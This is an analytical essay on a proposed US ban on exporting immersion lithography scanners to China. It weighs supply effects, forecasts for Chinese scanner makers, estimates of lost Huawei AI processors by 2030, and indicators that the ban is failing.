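China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to about $51.1 billion in 2025, according to calculations by the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. *Bill to ban sale of key AI chipmaking equipment to China* (intuitivefred888, 2026), a repost of an NBC News story, reports these figures. The Congressional Research Service puts the 2025 total at $50.4 billion.

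Supporters of the ban see a fivefold increase in imports that existing controls failed to stop. Opponents can answer that the same figures show how much China still depends on foreign suppliers and how much business those suppliers would lose. Silverado Policy Accelerator (2026) connects the growth mainly with older chips, which complicates both arguments. If most of the machines went to factories making older chips, the imports are weak evidence that the controls failed, and a wider ban would block a great deal of ordinary trade.

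If the Congressional Research Service's figure of $34.7 billion for 2022 fits into the same series, imports grew by about 22% a year before the main US controls and 13% a year afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused this slowdown, because markets often grow more slowly as they get larger. Growth was also uneven, at 17% in 2024, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025), and only 4% in 2025. Some buyers had probably ordered early for fear of new restrictions, and others had switched to Chinese machines.

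Customs data would be more useful if they showed which factory received each machine. A billion dollars of immersion scanners for SMIC adds the same amount to the total as a billion dollars of cleaning equipment for a maker of power chips.

### A cap on output or a guaranteed home market

Supporters of the ban expect it to limit China's supply of AI chips. Without new immersion scanners, SMIC and CXMT could not add many advanced production lines, so Chinese companies would have fewer processors for training and running AI models. Sarah Stewart, Silverado's chief executive, told NBC News that older scanners could otherwise let China make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. On this view, even a temporary shortage would be valuable if it came while AI was advancing fastest.

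Opponents expect the same shortage to create a market for Chinese scanners, whose makers could then learn from their customers' production problems. According to the AI Futures Project, ASML developed its EUV scanners this way with TSMC, whose EUV director described the two companies as "one team".

SMEE has struggled without such customers. It earned about $50 million from a 248-nanometre scanner in the early 2010s, then dropped the machine for lack of interest. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine" in its fabs. @lithos_graphein, the engineer who opposes the MATCH Act, concludes that letting ASML sell some immersion scanners in China "forever blocks" local rivals.

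Comparing types of equipment offers a partial test of the opponents' claim that losing foreign suppliers helps Chinese ones, and the results support it. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment purchases by Chinese fabs rose from about 10% to 35% in three years. Their share passed 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, where US controls had driven American suppliers out of some factories. In lithography, where ASML could still sell its older immersion scanners to most Chinese fabs, their share reached only 18%, and most of the Chinese machines were for packaging or much older chips.

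But most Chinese fabs could still buy many foreign etching and deposition machines during those years, and Chinese toolmakers grew anyway, so foreign sales do not always keep local rivals out. @lithos_graphein would reply that lithography is different, because even Nikon cannot get its good scanners into advanced fabs. He may be right about that, but "forever" is too strong when China's government can order its factories to buy local machines.

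The Chinese government already requires expanding fabs to buy half of their equipment at home. For now, a shortage of parts limits Chinese toolmakers more than a shortage of customers. Supplier delays have held back production in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. If the ban blocked 89 ASML scanners in 2027 and Aishengna built the 20 it plans, most of the buyers would get no new scanner.

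Dependence on foreign parts remains a weakness. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the scanners of Yuliangsheng, the Huawei-linked start-up, use projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells such lenses only to ASML, but Yuliangsheng's might have come from the second-hand market. Huawei is investing in Chinese makers of lenses and light sources to replace foreign parts. The same report gives a target of 12 scanners by the end of 2026, compared with about five in the reports on Aishengna. Yuliangsheng and Aishengna share staff and an address, so the two totals may include some of the same scanners.

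Both sides could be right at different times. In the first two or three years, the ban would mostly leave Chinese factories short of scanners. Later, once Chinese toolmakers could build more machines than the government's purchasing rule guaranteed them buyers for, the extra customers created by the ban would help them more. The judgment therefore depends on which years matter most. Someone who expects AI to give one country a decisive advantage before 2030 might accept a stronger Chinese lithography industry in 2035. @lithos_graphein thinks that "Time is Washington's friend", because China's present chips will become obsolete while ASML keeps its hold on the market.

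### When China could make its own machines

The forecasts differ so much partly because they are about different achievements:

| Forecast or target | Immersion scanners | EUV scanners |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7-nanometre production in 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5-nanometre production in 2037–2044 |
| UBS, 2026 | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | – |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
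| Chinese government | – | Chips from the prototype by 2028 |

Patel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's could both be right, because pre-commercial machines can appear years before commercial production starts. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006, but commercial production did not start until 2019. The Chinese government's target is 2028, but Reuters' sources consider 2030 more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2024, ASML's chief executive suggested only that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

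The AI Futures Project used two methods to derive its dates from ASML's history. The first measures how long the whole industry took to get from the first DUV research machine, in 1988, to the start of TSMC's 7-nanometre production, in 2018. Adding those 30 years to 2002, when SMEE was founded, gives 2032. The second method adds 27 years to 2011, the year of SMEE's 248-nanometre scanner, which gives 2038.

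The other method compares machines, and treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's 2007 systems. ASML shipped the NXT:1980Di eight years after those systems, and TSMC started 7-nanometre production 11 years after them. At the same pace, China would reach that stage between 2033 and 2036.

The first reports of Chinese production appeared a month after the forecast came out, and ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, presented them as an embarrassment for the forecasters. The news changes their estimate less than the headline suggests, because the forecast is about 7-nanometre chips in large volumes and the first five machines were for testing. If the 2026 machine matches the NXT:1950i, which the AI Futures Project dates to 2009, the second method would give 2032–2035, only a year earlier than before.

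A forecast based on ASML alone could still easily be wrong. China may move faster than ASML did because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked, can take apart the ASML machines it owns and has recruited former ASML staff. AI may also speed up the design and the software. But ASML had Zeiss and other world-class suppliers from the start, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university laboratories.

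China's EUV programme has further to go. Tom's Hardware reports that one Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines.

### How many AI chips the ban could prevent by 2030

Suppose no foreign immersion scanners reach Chinese companies from the start of 2027. The number of scanners SMIC would lose is a poor measure of the effect, because making AI processors requires so few of them. On the middle estimates used earlier, SMIC needs only about five more scanners to raise its advanced output by 20,000 wafers a month, the increase SemiAnalysis forecast for 2027. Chinese companies could probably find those five among the more than 300 they already have.

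The ban could affect memory more. CXMT also needs immersion scanners for new DRAM lines, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to limit Huawei's output for the next few years. CXMT could expand its production of high-bandwidth memory about tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030, since analysts expect it to triple its total DRAM capacity and raise the share used for high-bandwidth memory from 9% to more than 30%. A scanner ban could prevent CXMT from tripling its capacity, but the company could still convert existing lines to high-bandwidth memory.

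In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for China, 600,000 wafers a month go into high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030, enough for Huawei to make processors equal to 12–18 million H100s that year. A tenfold increase at CXMT would provide 300,000 wafers a month, enough for the equivalent of 6–9 million H100s. That is about 12–18 million Ascend 950s, since each has about half the computing power of an H100.

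| Ascend 950 equivalents in 2030 | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output without the ban | 12 million | 18 million |
| Part that depends on new DRAM capacity | 8 million | 12 million |
| Share of that capacity CXMT adds anyway | 90% | None |
| **Processors lost in 2030** | **0.8 million** | **12 million** |
| Output that remains | 11.2 million | 6 million |

In the small-effect case, CXMT buys scanners before the deadline, finds used ones or gets enough Chinese machines. In the other case, it does none of these. Output would still be growing quickly in 2028 and 2029, so the losses in those years would be smaller than in 2030. If they came to a third of the 2030 loss, the total loss by the end of 2030 would be between 1 million and 16 million processors.

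The large-effect case can be checked against SMIC's capacity. A wafer holds about 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's. If 35% of dies work and 80% of processors survive packaging, each wafer produces about 20 processors. If SMIC's advanced output stayed at 80,000 wafers a month and a third went to Ascends, Huawei would get 6.4 million processors a year, close to the 6 million in the table.

The range is wide because nobody knows how well CXMT could replace the missing scanners. The estimate also assumes optimistic Chinese memory production, so the true loss could be smaller than in either column if CXMT's expansion falters for other reasons. It leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese designers, smuggled memory and processors that use slower memory. The MATCH Act's separate cut-off of advanced factories could push the result towards the large-effect case, because CXMT would also lose foreign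 etching and deposition tools.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100 equivalents in 2028. In the large-effect case, the ban would reduce Huawei's 2030 output from about 9% of that Nvidia total to 3%. In the small-effect case, Huawei's output would stay near 6%. The ban could therefore greatly affect how much AI computing China has, with much less effect on who is ahead.

### Signs that the ban is failing or no longer needed

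SemiAnalysis's forecasts offer a rough baseline. If CXMT used 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2028, as SemiAnalysis expects, the ban would hardly be limiting memory production. If SMIC's advanced output also kept growing by 20,000 wafers a month each year, Chinese companies would probably be moving scanners from older production or getting them elsewhere. Analysts could check for moved scanners by looking for fabs that suddenly stop making 28-nanometre chips.

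Teardowns would help show where the parts came from. If engineers opened an Ascend processor from 2028 and found recent Samsung memory inside, smuggling would be a bigger problem than scanner sales. Chinese memory in every new processor would suggest that CXMT had overcome the shortage.

The ban would also be failing if it raised memory prices for ordinary buyers while Huawei's output of AI processors stayed on its earlier path, because it would not be achieving its main purpose. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that disrupting CXMT and YMTC would add to the pressure on memory prices for consumer devices and servers.

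Another sign would be a shift from printing finer transistors to stacking chips. Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in its Ascend processors from 2030, which would fit in more transistors without better scanners. Epoch AI found that US rules don't control most of the machines used for stacking. China's share of revenue at Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The December version of the MATCH Act reportedly names these machines. If stacking worked on large AI processors, controls on bonders could matter more than controls on scanners.

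The ban on scanners would no longer be needed once Chinese machines could do the same work in large numbers. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published throughput and yield, and for deliveries close to the 20 planned for 2027. The AI Futures Project also gives more weight to machines in working fabs than to announcements. But under a ban, Chinese fabs would have to use local scanners even if the scanners were bad, so the number in use would be weaker evidence than it is today. Overlay and yield figures would be better evidence, as would an order from a chipmaker outside China that could have bought from ASML.
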